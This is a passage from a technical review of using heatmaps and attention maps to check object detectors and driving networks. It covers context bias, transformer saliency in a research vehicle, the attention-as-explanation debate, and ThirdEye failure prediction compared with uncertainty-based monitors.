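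Kayhan and van Gemert (2022), in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*, measured how much context is useful on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They blacked out everything except the object, then uncovered the surroundings step by step. Two common detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, were most accurate with 100 pixels uncovered on each side of the object, at 90.2% and 87%. Uncovering more made them slightly less accurate. Some classes depended heavily on context. Without it, Faster R-CNN's accuracy on bottles fell by 61%.

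Heatmaps of ordinary detections are consistent with this. Besides the example of the tap above the sink, Petsiuk and colleagues found that a detector used ski poles to recognise skis. They also warn that scoring a heatmap by its overlap with the object assumes the model uses only the object.

### When objects turn up in unusual places

Relying on the surroundings can cause errors when they are misleading. Kayhan and van Gemert built an extreme case from small pictures of clothes. Networks had to tell pullovers from shirts, and in training each was always surrounded by the same three other items. With those items in place, networks that received the surroundings were right 99.7% to 100% of the time. When the researchers swapped the surrounding items, accuracy fell to between 0% and 1.8%. A network that received only the cropped garment was right 87.9% of the time in both cases.

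Real surroundings are never that reliable, so the effect on real images is smaller but still large. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025), in *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, cut cars, people and other objects out of street scenes and pasted them onto random backgrounds. The score of a detector based on ResNet-50 fell from 65.4 to 43.1 out of 100. Pasting can leave unnatural edges, which may account for some of the drop. Keeping object and background apart inside the network raised the score on random backgrounds to 59.8, but this method needs an exact outline of every object in advance, which a car does not have.

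The problem persists in newer and larger models. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, sorted real photographs by whether an object appears with its usual neighbours, such as a skateboard with a person, or with unusual ones, such as a skateboard with a cat. Five families of models scored 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower with unusual neighbours. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and more training data did not reduce it.

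The heatmap check cannot catch missed objects, so it matters whether these errors are missed objects or false detections. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) placed single objects from COCO on new natural backgrounds and ran five detectors on the images. Missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false detections fell by 33% to 61%. False detections fell partly because the researchers picked backgrounds without detectable objects, which left less that a detector could misidentify.

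Context can cause false reports too. When Kayhan and van Gemert blacked out the object and left only its surroundings, both detectors could still identify traffic lights. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) erased single objects from photographs and filled the gaps with plausible background. After they erased a car from one street scene, a network that labels every pixel marked a sidewalk where there was none. They also tested a network that lists the objects in a picture. In 34% of cases, its score for an object was higher after they erased the object itself than after they erased one of its neighbours. They argue that a good model should use context when it is available but still recognise objects without it.

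### Opposite errors with the same share

We cannot tell from the share of heat on the object whether a detector meets that standard. For example, we can apply the formula for dividing credit to two hypothetical detectors, each given an image of a pedestrian on a pavement. The first reports a pedestrian only if it finds both a person-like shape and a pavement, while the second does so if it finds either.

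| Visible part of the image | Score if both are needed | Score if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Person only | 0 | 1 |
| Pavement only | 0 | 1 |
| Person and pavement | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting share of heat on the person | 50% | 50% |

The detector that needs both the pedestrian and the pavement will miss a pedestrian on a motorway, while the one that needs only one of them will report pedestrians who aren't there on empty pavements. Both detectors produce the same heatmap for an ordinary pedestrian, and a monitor with a threshold of 60% would raise a false alarm for each.

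To tell them apart, a monitor could black out the contents of the box and run the detector again. If the detector still reports a pedestrian, the surroundings alone are enough to produce the detection, which is a better reason for suspicion than a low share. This would require one extra run per detection. It would still cause false alarms, because a detector that can identify a traffic light from its surroundings would fail the test even when the traffic light is real.

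## Attention weights as the heatmap: a transformer detector in a research vehicle

Running the detector again for every detection may take too long in a moving car. A transformer detector computes attention weights every time it runs, and software can turn these into a heatmap more quickly. Researchers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany applied this idea first to recorded camera images and then in a research vehicle that shows the heatmaps on its dashboard.

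In *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023), Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein computed attention maps for SpatialDETR, which detects objects in 3D using only six cameras around a car. In *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models* (2026), Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues then used CMT, which combines six cameras with LiDAR, and put a LiDAR-only version into the research vehicle.

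### From object queries to a heatmap

CMT first turns the sensor data into tokens, which are lists of numbers that each describe a small piece of the input. The LiDAR data become a grid of 180 by 180 cells seen from above, or 32,400 tokens. Each camera image becomes a grid of 40 by 100, so the six cameras add 24,000 tokens.

The detector also has a fixed number of object queries, internal vectors that can each become one detection. In each of six layers, the queries exchange information with one another (self-attention) and then collect information from the sensor tokens (cross-attention). After the last layer, a small network turns each query into a box, a class label and a class score.

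The heatmap comes from the cross-attention. The detector computes two vectors from each token $s$: a key $k_s$, which it compares with the query $q$, and a value $v_s$, which holds the information to pass on. If $d$ is the length of the vectors, the attention weight of the token and the information that the query receives are

$$a_s = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_s/\sqrt d}}{\sum_t e^{\,q\cdot k_t/\sqrt d}} \qquad\qquad \text{received} = \sum_s a_s v_s$$

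The weights are positive and add up to 1 over all 56,400 tokens. Each layer computes eight sets of weights in parallel, one for each of eight "heads" that have learned to respond to different things. Across the six layers, every query therefore has 48 weights for each token, which the software has to combine into one.

Beemelmanns and colleagues settled on the plain average, which they call mean fusion. Suppose a token on a pedestrian's legs has a weight of 0.12 in all eight heads of one layer and zero in the other five layers. Mean fusion gives it 0.02, while max fusion, which keeps the largest weight, gives it 0.12. A third option uses only the last layer, so the token would get 0.12 if that layer is the one with the nonzero weights, and zero otherwise.

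In 2023, Beemelmanns and colleagues examined the layers of SpatialDETR and found that attention in each was concentrated on a different part of a pedestrian, tending toward the lower torso and legs. They concluded that a map from one layer shows only part of what the detector used. The D-RISE maps of people described earlier were hottest on the upper body, so a monitor would need reference maps made with its own detector and heatmap method.

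### How much each sensor contributed

The same weights give a number for each sensor. The contribution of sensor $m$ is the attention on its tokens, $F_m$, divided by all the attention:

$$C_m = \frac{\sum_q \sum_{s\in F_m} a_{q,s}}{\sum_q \sum_{s} a_{q,s}}$$

Suppose the weights for one pedestrian add up to 0.60 on the LiDAR tokens, 0.25 on the front camera, 0.10 on the front-left camera and 0.05 on the other four cameras together. Because the weights total 1, the LiDAR contributed 60% and the front camera 25%.

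The formula adds up all the selected queries, which can hide an unusual one. If a frame has ten detections like this one and a ghost with only 5% of its attention on the LiDAR, the LiDAR's contribution for the frame is (10 × 0.60 + 0.05) / 11, or 55%. A drop from 60% to 55% would be easy to miss on a display. To catch the ghost, a monitor would have to compute the fraction for each detection, as Beemelmanns and colleagues do in one of their illustrations.

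A sensor's contribution also depends on how many tokens it supplies. The LiDAR supplies 57% of CMT's tokens and each camera 7%. A query that spread its attention evenly over all tokens would therefore show a LiDAR contribution of 57%, which could be mistaken for a preference for LiDAR.

Real objects often show up well in only one sensor, so a detection that relies almost entirely on one sensor isn't necessarily suspicious. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector on the same nuScenes recordings and checked which of the 187,544 labelled objects each one found.

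| Object | Both | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% |
| Truck | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% |
| Pedestrian | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| Traffic cone | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% |

Of the pedestrians detected, 55% were found by only one detector. An alarm for every detection supported by a single sensor could therefore flag more than half of them. Some of the misses are probably misplaced boxes, since a camera-only detector can detect a pedestrian but misjudge the distance. Comparing two separate detectors is also different from measuring attention shares inside one. Still, a monitor would at least need different limits for cones and trucks. Distance also matters, because detections by the camera alone were most common at 10 to 30 metres, where Cao and colleagues say designers usually expect LiDAR to do better.

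Attention weights can't show whether a sensor counted for or against a detection, because they are never negative. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can. It runs the network once with all sensors and records how each unit responded, then traces each sensor's part through the network separately, keeping those responses fixed. If a unit receives 3 from the camera and −1 from the radar, the sum is 2 and ReLU lets it through unchanged, so the method credits the camera with 3 and the radar with −1. Without the recorded response, ReLU would have turned the radar's −1 into zero, and the parts would no longer add up to the output. Knowing that the radar data counted against a reported car might be useful for a monitor, though the method needs extra computation that reading attention weights does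 not.

### Masking the hot and cold parts of a scene

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested the faithfulness of their maps by masking parts of the nuScenes validation recordings. For the LiDAR, they deleted all points in selected grid cells. For the cameras, they replaced selected pixels with the image's average colour. They increased the masked fraction from 0 to 100% and measured the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it describes them.

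In the positive test, they masked the hottest regions first. If the map is faithful, the score should drop quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. In the negative test, they masked the coldest regions first. With a faithful map, the score should then stay high for as long as possible, leaving a large area. The detector's NDS without masking was about 0.73, so an area of 73 would mean masking had no effect. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how well each map separates important from unimportant input.

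| Map | Hottest first (lower is better) | Coldest first (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.19 | 52.47 | 0.28 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.34 | 60.45 | 43.11 |
| Max fusion | 12.89 | 65.52 | 52.63 |
| Mean fusion | 12.22 | 65.65 | 53.43 |
| Last layer only | 11.21 | 64.61 | 53.40 |

All three attention maps clearly beat Grad-CAM, and they need no backward pass. The choice among the three hardly matters. Beemelmanns and colleagues prefer mean fusion as the best compromise, but the last layer did better in the positive test. The two differ by only 0.03 in the last column.

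The ranking was different in 2023. For SpatialDETR, max fusion and Grad-CAM did best, followed by mean fusion and then the last layer. It is unclear whether the LiDAR data, the detector or something else caused the difference, so anyone who uses attention maps with a new detector should repeat the comparison.

### One map for all detections

These tests are good evidence that attention highlights the parts of a scene that matter to the detector, but much weaker evidence about whether the map for one detection shows what caused it.

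One reason is that the software merges the maps before the test, keeping the highest weight for each token from any of the selected detections. For example, a scene might contain a parked car and a ghost pedestrian that the detector reports because of that car.

| Detection | Weight on the car | Weight where the pedestrian should be | Weight elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
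| Ghost pedestrian | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Merged map | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The ghost's own map is clearly abnormal, with 80% of its attention on the car. The merged map looks normal because it shows only a hot car, as it should.

The NDS also depends on labelled objects. If masking makes a ghost disappear, the score does not fall and may rise. A map could therefore pass both tests even if it highlighted the wrong inputs for every ghost.

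The tests also don't require a very detailed heatmap. Masking the hottest regions mostly hides the objects themselves, so any detector would miss them. A map that coloured in every detected box would probably do well too, even though it wouldn't show what the detector had used. The researchers could check this by adding such a map as another baseline.

The sensor contributions are also untested. The researchers masked the same fraction of every camera image and of the LiDAR grid, so the result depends on the ranking within each sensor, not on how attention is divided between sensors. A better test would switch off one sensor and check whether the detections that supposedly relied on it disappear first. CMT might often keep those detections, because Beemelmanns and colleagues trained it with whole sensors randomly missing. It could then still detect an object from camera data alone, even if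 80% of the attention for that detection had been on the LiDAR.

### The prototype in the vehicle

The research vehicle is called karl. and has two front-facing LiDARs. Beemelmanns and colleagues switched off the camera part of the detector to avoid synchronising and calibrating the sensors with limited training data. They reduced the LiDAR grid to 128 by 128 cells and retrained the detector on recordings they collected and labelled themselves.

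On an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, the detector took 24.4 ms on average, and 99% of runs finished within 28.8 ms. A LiDAR that completes ten scans a second leaves 100 ms for each, so the detector easily keeps up.

The dashboard shows the detections, their estimated uncertainty and the attention map laid over the 3D scene. A human operator judges whether the map makes sense. The software does not compare the map with the boxes or flag any detections. The prototype therefore shows that a car can produce attention maps in real time, but not that the maps catch errors.

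The faithfulness results also come from a different version of the detector, with cameras, a finer grid and different training data. The vehicle's detector uses only LiDAR, so the split between camera and LiDAR is always 0 to 100, and tests in the vehicle cannot yet show whether the split is useful on the road.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language model researchers had argued years earlier about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019, *Attention is not Explanation*) tested networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. They reasoned that if attention explains an output, it should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different output.

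Neither held consistently. On film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of deleting each word, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For one negative review, the network's attention was mostly on the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that put the attention on "was" and gave practically the same prediction.

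Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but did not accept the second argument. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. A trained network computes its weights from the text and may be unable to produce the alternative ones. Also, another possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

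They therefore trained complete networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. This partly worked, but the weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's results suggested. They then gave the weights to a simple model that processes each word separately. On film reviews, it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original weights evidently contained information about which words mattered. On one of the four datasets, about patients with anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well.

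Part of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. A monitor needs a faithful map. A plausible but unfaithful map on a dashboard could even do harm by reassuring the operator that a falsely detected object is real.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments, and cites later work that found the answer depends heavily on the task. Results for text therefore don't settle the question for object detectors, but there are also specific reasons for caution with detectors.

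A large weight need not have a large effect, because the query receives each token's value multiplied by its weight. If one token has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 5, the query receives 1.0, all of it from the second token. The heatmap would still show the first token as four times as hot as the second.

A token's location can also mislead, because an image network mixes information from neighbouring parts of the picture before the attention step. A token inside a pedestrian's box can therefore contain information about the pavement or an awning beside the pedestrian. The attention map would show the heat inside the box even if the detection depended on the awning. This is a serious weakness for a check that looks for evidence outside the box.

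Finally, the cross-attention map leaves out the information that queries exchange with one another. A query for a ghost pedestrian could take information from the query for a nearby car without attending to the car itself. In 2023, Beemelmanns and colleagues also tried Gradient Rollout, which tracks this exchange, but it did worse in the removal tests than the simpler averages. They suspect that it doesn't suit this type of detector.

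### Newer results on image classifiers

Recent studies of image classifiers are less favourable to attention than the Aachen tests. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed 196 image patches one by one, in both orders, and took the difference between the two areas, as in the last column of the table above. On the ImageNet photo collection, attention rollout scored 0.269, while three other methods scored between 0.340 and 0.382. The gap was much wider on a two-class test with photographs from the VOC collection, where attention rollout scored 0.148 and the other methods scored between 0.403 and 0.463.

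*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 heatmap methods on eight networks. Rollout's maps changed little when the image changed slightly, but they located the object poorly. The methods that did best on older convolutional networks were often not the best on transformers. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends treating attention maps as qualitative pictures rather than faithful measurements.

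These results don't contradict the Aachen ones, because rollout explains one label for the whole image, whereas CMT's maps show directly which sensor tokens each object query used. The results suggest that good results for attention in one kind of transformer are only weak evidence about another kind.

### Randomising the detector

A heatmap can look convincing but have little to do with what the network has learned. It may just trace the edges in the picture, for example. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a simple test, which replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and computes the map again. If the map stays much the same, it can't explain what the network learned. For the network $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes with the weights and passes the test.

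In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tried this on three detectors with four gradient-based methods. They judged the changes by eye on 15 images, scoring aspects such as texture and artefacts for a total of up to 7. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with every method and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with two of the methods but only 1 with the other two, because its maps showed a checkerboard pattern unrelated to the image. The result depended more on the detector than on the heatmap method.

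One of their criteria assumes that a good map focuses on the object inside the box, but the traffic-sign experiment gives reason to doubt this. They also did not test attention maps.

In 2023, Beemelmanns and colleagues tested the heatmaps on SpatialDETR by randomising its weights. When all the weights were random, the maps were meaningless, so the method passed. When they randomised only the transformer and kept the trained image network, the maps were very noisy but still highlighted some relevant objects. Part of the heat on objects may therefore come from the image network, which makes objects stand out even without trained queries. Here too the researchers judged the maps by eye. A numerical comparison would show how much of the map remains when the transformer is randomised, and a monitor should not rely on that part.

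### What a check on single detections would need

The software in the Aachen vehicle makes a separate attention map for each detection, then merges the maps. To check a detection, it could keep the separate map, project the 3D box onto the LiDAR grid and the camera images, and add up the attention inside the box. On the LiDAR grid, this check would be crude for small objects. Detectors for nuScenes usually cover a square about 108 m on a side, so with 180 cells along each side, a cell is 0.6 m wide and a pedestrian fills only one or two.

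Xiang and colleagues tested attention maps for single detections on camera images. With Deformable DETR on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, 86% of the heat in their maps fell inside the labelled box, compared with 13% for ODAM. When they added the hottest regions to an empty image, the class score recovered faster than with any other method they tried. When they removed the hottest regions, D-RISE and ODAM did slightly better. But they evaluated the maps only on correct detections, so the averages don't show whether maps for false detections look different.

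The 86% also depends on how they combined the layers. A plain average gave 62% on the same detections. Their own rule multiplies two kinds of average, one of which is low wherever any layer has little heat, so heat that appears in only some layers mostly vanishes. This makes a tidier map, but it might remove the trace of an awning that only one layer used. They compared the rules by how well the heat was concentrated on the object and did not report removal tests for each rule, so the tidier map may not be more faithful to what the detector used.

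Xiang and colleagues needed 0.34 to 0.37 seconds per object to compute the maps on the large Cityscapes images, even without extra runs of the detector. That is far too slow for a car. Much of that time probably goes into enlarging the maps to the full size of the image. A monitor could skip that step and add up the weights on the maps' original grid.

They also trained detectors to keep their attention near the labelled objects. For Deformable DETR on everyday photographs, this raised the share of attention inside the box from 79% to 94% and slightly improved detection. Like Gu's training penalty for a 3D detector, this training could make the share less useful for finding ghosts.

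The experiment proposed earlier for SECOND, which compares ghosts with similar true positives, would also suit CMT. The detector already supplies the attention weights, and the nuScenes recordings have the labels. When researchers remove the input with the highest weight for one detection, they should also check whether neighbouring detections remain.

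## Unusual heatmaps as a warning of driving failure: ThirdEye

ThirdEye raises an alarm when the heatmap for a whole camera frame looks unusual. It monitors DAVE-2, a network designed by Nvidia that produces no object detections for ThirdEye to check. DAVE-2 learned to steer by imitating a human driver. It takes an image from a front camera and outputs only a steering angle, between 25° left and 25° right.

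*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) is still relevant to checking detections because it uses software to analyze the heatmaps, a step that the Aachen vehicle leaves to a human operator. The software is designed to warn of a failure before the car leaves the road.

### From a heatmap to an alarm

ThirdEye works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for the frame with SmoothGrad, a gradient method. The software makes 20 copies of the image with random noise added, computes the gradient of the steering angle for each copy, and averages the results. This removes much of the speckle of a single gradient map.
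2. Reduce the heatmap to one score.
3. Group the scores into short windows of consecutive frames, and keep either the highest score in each window or the mean.
4. Raise an alarm if the result is above a threshold set on normal driving.

Stocco and colleagues tried three scores for step 2. The first and simplest is the average heat over all pixels. The second is the average change in heat since the previous frame, on the theory that an uncertain network's heatmap changes more from frame to frame. The third is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. This autoencoder compresses each heatmap to two numbers. They trained it only on heatmaps from normal driving, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. It serves a similar purpose to the reference maps for traffic signs, but one autoencoder can learn several normal patterns, such as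 those for a straight road and a left-hand bend.

The change in heat between frames can be large even when the average heat stays the same. Suppose a map has four pixels, the first two on the road and the last two in the trees. In one frame their heat is (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0), and in the next it is (0, 0, 0.2, 0.8). The average is 0.25 both times, although all the heat has moved from the road to the trees. The average size of the change per pixel is 0.5, which would stand out.

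However, the published formula for the change score averages gains and losses without first taking absolute values, so they would cancel out here and give a score of zero. The code may well use absolute values, since the researchers fitted the scores with a distribution that allows only positive numbers. If it takes them only after averaging, the score still misses heat that moves without changing in total.

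Stocco and colleagues expected heat to be weaker and more scattered during bad driving, which suggests a low average, yet the average-heat score triggers the alarm when the average is high. The score still worked fairly well, possibly because the software rescales each map so that its hottest pixel is 1. A scattered map would then have a higher average than a concentrated one.

The software sets the threshold by fitting a Gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, to the scores from normal driving. The curve has one parameter for its shape and one for its scale. If the shape is 2 and the scale is 0.1, the average score is 0.2, about 5% of scores are above 0.47, and 1% are above 0.66. Engineers can therefore choose a false-alarm rate and use the curve to find the matching threshold. Counting very high scores directly would give an unreliable estimate because they are rare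 in normal driving. Stocco and colleagues chose 5%, which means a false alarm about every 20 seconds if each window lasts one second.

ThirdEye needs no examples of failures, which is an advantage because nobody can collect a representative set of everything that might go wrong.

### Bad weather and faulty networks

The researchers tested ThirdEye in a driving simulator from the online school Udacity, on a closed track at a constant 30 mph. A failure meant that the car left the track. They caused failures in three ways:

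- Extreme conditions: 21 laps with darkness, rain, snow or fog, some of them combined, and large changes in lighting.
- Milder conditions: 30 laps with rain, fog or snow at ten intensities each, but without the lighting changes.
- Faulty networks: 20 laps in sunshine, driven by versions of DAVE-2 with deliberate faults, such as wrong labels in the training data or a poor learning rate. The researchers left out networks that failed from the very start.

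These laps produced 349 failures, about two thirds of them from faulty networks. For each failure, the researchers checked whether the monitor raised an alarm in the window one, two or three seconds beforehand. A car at 30 mph travels about 40 metres in three seconds.

The ThirdEye paper compares its monitor with SelfOracle, which Stocco, Weiss and colleagues introduced in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020). SelfOracle also uses an autoencoder and a Gamma distribution, but it rebuilds the camera image instead of a heatmap. It can therefore detect fog, but not how the driving network uses the image. In its original test, SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead.

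The table shows averages over the three sets of laps, all with a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms in normal driving. Recall is the proportion of failures that the monitor predicted. F3 combines precision and recall but gives recall much more weight.

| Score | Window | Precision | Recall | Recall 1 s before | Recall 3 s before | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average heat | highest | 55% | 89% | 94% | 88% | 83 |
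| Change in heat | highest | 44% | 99% | 100% | 98% | 85 |
| Autoencoder on heatmaps | highest | 44% | 96% | 95% | 96% | 85 |
| SelfOracle | highest | 31% | 86% | 96% | 75% | 57 |
| Average heat | mean | 39% | 50% | 41% | 55% | 47 |
| Change in heat | mean | 38% | 67% | 74% | 63% | 61 |
| Autoencoder on heatmaps | mean | 30% | 60% | 64% | 55% | 53 |
| SelfOracle | mean | 18% | 61% | 79% | 48% | 39 |

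The headline result, that ThirdEye predicts 98% of failures up to three seconds ahead, comes from the second row. Precision in that row was 44%, or about 127 false alarms for every 100 correct ones. Keeping the highest score in each window worked much better than taking the mean, probably because a brief spike can be an early sign of trouble and averaging smooths it away.

A heatmap can help when the fault is in the network and the images look normal. In one such failure, the network missed a right-hand bend and drove the car straight off the road. The change in heat spiked a few seconds earlier, but SelfOracle's error rose above its threshold only once the car had left the track, because the images had looked normal until then.

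### How far to trust the precision and the lead over SelfOracle

Stocco and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate but report only precision, which depends heavily on how many failures a test contains. If a monitor raises 100 false alarms and predicts all 60 failures in a test, its precision is 38%. If it predicts all 230 failures in another test with the same 100 false alarms, its precision is 70%. The change score's precision was 30% and 34% in the two weather tests and 69% with faulty networks, which caused many more failures. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that ThirdEye raised fewer false alarms there. On a real road, where failures are rare, precision would be much lower.

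The lead over SelfOracle may also be smaller than it looks. With precision $P$ and recall $R$, the combined score is

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P R}{9P + R}$$

In extreme conditions, SelfOracle had an average precision of 23% and a recall of 87%, which would give an F3 of 68, but the published value is 33. Averaging F3 separately over different kinds of weather could explain some of this gap. But the same three F3 values, 33, 32 and 33, appear for both versions of SelfOracle, even though the two versions differ in precision and recall, so a copying error seems possible. With 68 instead of 33, SelfOracle's overall F3 would be about 69, not 57. ThirdEye would still be ahead at 85, but by much less than the reported 49%.

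### The advantage did not hold up overall

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), two of whom worked on ThirdEye, ran a new comparison on the same benchmarks in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They added two monitors that estimate how uncertain the steering angle is.

One is a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same data. The monitor measures how much their steering angles differ. If five networks output 2°, 3°, 2°, 3° and 2°, the standard deviation is 0.5°. If they output −10°, 0°, 5°, 12° and −4°, it is 7.5°, and the monitor should raise an alarm. The other, MC-Dropout, runs a single network many times with different neurons switched off at random and measures how much the outputs vary.

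Grewal and colleagues also corrected the windows, which had all been 15 frames long in the earlier work. Because different computers had recorded the drives at different frame rates, 15 frames did not always cover the same amount of time. The new comparison included 265 failures.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3 | Recall, extreme conditions | Recall, milder conditions | Recall, faulty networks |
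|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66 | 94% | 75% | 95% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75 | 95% | 84% | 57% |
| MC-Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76 | 96% | 83% | 95% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 90 | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 94 | 100% | 90% | 93% |

ThirdEye now had a lower F3 than SelfOracle, mainly because about three quarters of its alarms were false. It was still much better at predicting failures of faulty networks, where looking inside the network should help most. But an ensemble of five networks did almost as well on these failures and raised no false alarms.

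Grewal and colleagues attribute the changed results for the two older monitors to the new windows, but the thresholds changed too. In 2022 both monitors had a target of 5% false alarms. The new table lists each at its best setting, which was 1% for SelfOracle and still 5% for ThirdEye. A stricter threshold usually raises precision, so we can't tell how much of the reversal is due to the windows.

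ThirdEye was also 105 times slower than "Deep Ensembles". On a processor without a graphics card, the ensemble of five took 2.5 ms per image and the ensemble of 50 took 17.7 ms, so ThirdEye would have taken about a quarter of a second or nearly two seconds, depending on which ensemble the figure refers to. A graphics card would help, but SmoothGrad would still need 20 gradient computations for every frame.

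### Why ensembles did well in one study and badly in another

*MarMot* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) reused the ThirdEye recordings and added drives by a small rover that follows coloured tape on a laboratory floor. It did not test ThirdEye, and suggests that the computation ThirdEye needs may prevent people from adopting it. MarMot's monitor makes a small change to the image and runs the driving network again. For example, if the monitor mirrors the image, the network should steer just as sharply in the opposite direction.

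In this study, an ensemble of ten predicted only 26% of the weather failures in the simulator and 22% of those caused by faulty networks, while SelfOracle predicted 100% and 79%. But on the rover, the same version of SelfOracle predicted at most 10% of any type of failure. Good results in the simulator may not carry over to a physical vehicle, and nobody seems to have tested ThirdEye on one.

The choice of networks may explain part of the difference between the ensembles. Grewal and colleagues kept only networks that could drive several laps without a mistake, then ran them on existing recordings. For the laps with faulty networks, the healthy networks seem to have processed images recorded while a faulty network steered. Disagreement among them would then show that the car was in an unusual position, not that the faulty network was uncertain.

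Ayerdi and colleagues instead trained ten networks with the same fault for the rover tests. That ensemble predicted 53% of failures on one circuit and 33% on the other. Networks trained on the same wrong labels may agree on the same wrong angle. Ayerdi and colleagues also set their thresholds differently, at 10% above the highest score seen in normal driving, so the figures are not directly comparable.

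### Unfamiliar conditions that the car can handle

A monitor trained only on normal driving detects unusual situations, including ones the car may handle well. Stocco and colleagues define false alarms as alarms on normal, sunny laps, although they also describe precision as measured in anomalous conditions. By their definition, an alarm in light fog would not count as false even if the car drove through without difficulty.

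Ayerdi and colleagues tested this case by recording laps in which mildly faulty networks stayed on the track throughout. The mirror test, their best monitor for predicting failures of faulty networks on the rover, raised an alarm on 53% of these laps on one circuit and 23% on the other. The ensemble did so on 43% and 13%. ThirdEye could also raise false alarms, since a light mist may change the heatmap without making the steering worse.

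Monitors that flag unusual conditions can also miss failures, because a car can crash in conditions that look normal. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) ran the driving software Baidu Apollo in simulated traffic and tried to predict collisions within the next three seconds. One monitor followed the SelfOracle approach, using an autoencoder trained on collision-free driving, but its input was messages between Apollo's modules instead of camera images. Its AUROC was 0.579 on a highway where other cars cut in and 0.714 at an intersection. A monitor trained on recorded collisions reached 0.774 and 0.918, respectively.

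The comparison gave the second monitor an advantage, because it was trained on collisions in the same two kinds of traffic, and it didn't test heatmaps. Still, it suggests that detecting unusual conditions predicts collisions less well than it predicts a car running off an empty track in a snowstorm.

### An alarm about the frame, not the object

When ThirdEye raises an alarm, the car can slow down, stop or hand control to the driver. The alarm applies to everything in view, so the car cannot use it to discard a false detection and keep the real ones. In fog, for example, the alarm might correctly signal unfamiliar conditions even if every detected pedestrian is real.

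A single ghost on a sunny day might not trigger an alarm. Each input image for DAVE-2 has 44,800 pixels, and a distant pedestrian's box of 20 by 40 pixels covers 1.8% of them. If the heat in that box rose by 0.5, the average for the frame would rise by only 0.009. A lane-keeping network may also not use the part of the image where another network detects a ghost.

A ghost detection can also leave a monitor less time to react. A car usually leaves the road after a series of poor steering angles, so a monitor has a few seconds to detect the problem. A ghost detection is an error as soon as it appears, and the car may brake for it almost immediately. The good results three seconds before a failure therefore give little indication of how quickly a monitor could detect a ghost.

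Parts of ThirdEye could still be useful for single detections. Engineers could train an autoencoder on the heatmaps of correct pedestrian detections instead of preparing several reference maps, then set the threshold from correct detections without collecting ghosts. But if a ghost's heatmap looks like that of a real pedestrian, as the averages in *FFAM* suggest, the autoencoder would rebuild it just as well.

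The car could apply the change score to an object it tracks over several frames. If the heatmap for a detected pedestrian highlights a head in one frame and a shop awning in the next, that change would be a reason to doubt the detection. But a bush that the detector mistakes for a pedestrian would probably pass this test, since its heatmap could stay much the same from frame to frame.

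## Plausibility checks that do not use heatmaps

A monitor does not need a heatmap to test whether the bush is a pedestrian. It can run a second network on the contents of the box, compare the box with the laser points and the ground, or track how the object moves. Other monitors use the detector's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output, and some of these can also warn of missed objects. A heatmap check is only worth running if it catches errors that these checks miss, or catches the same errors with less computation.

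### Arms, legs and wheels

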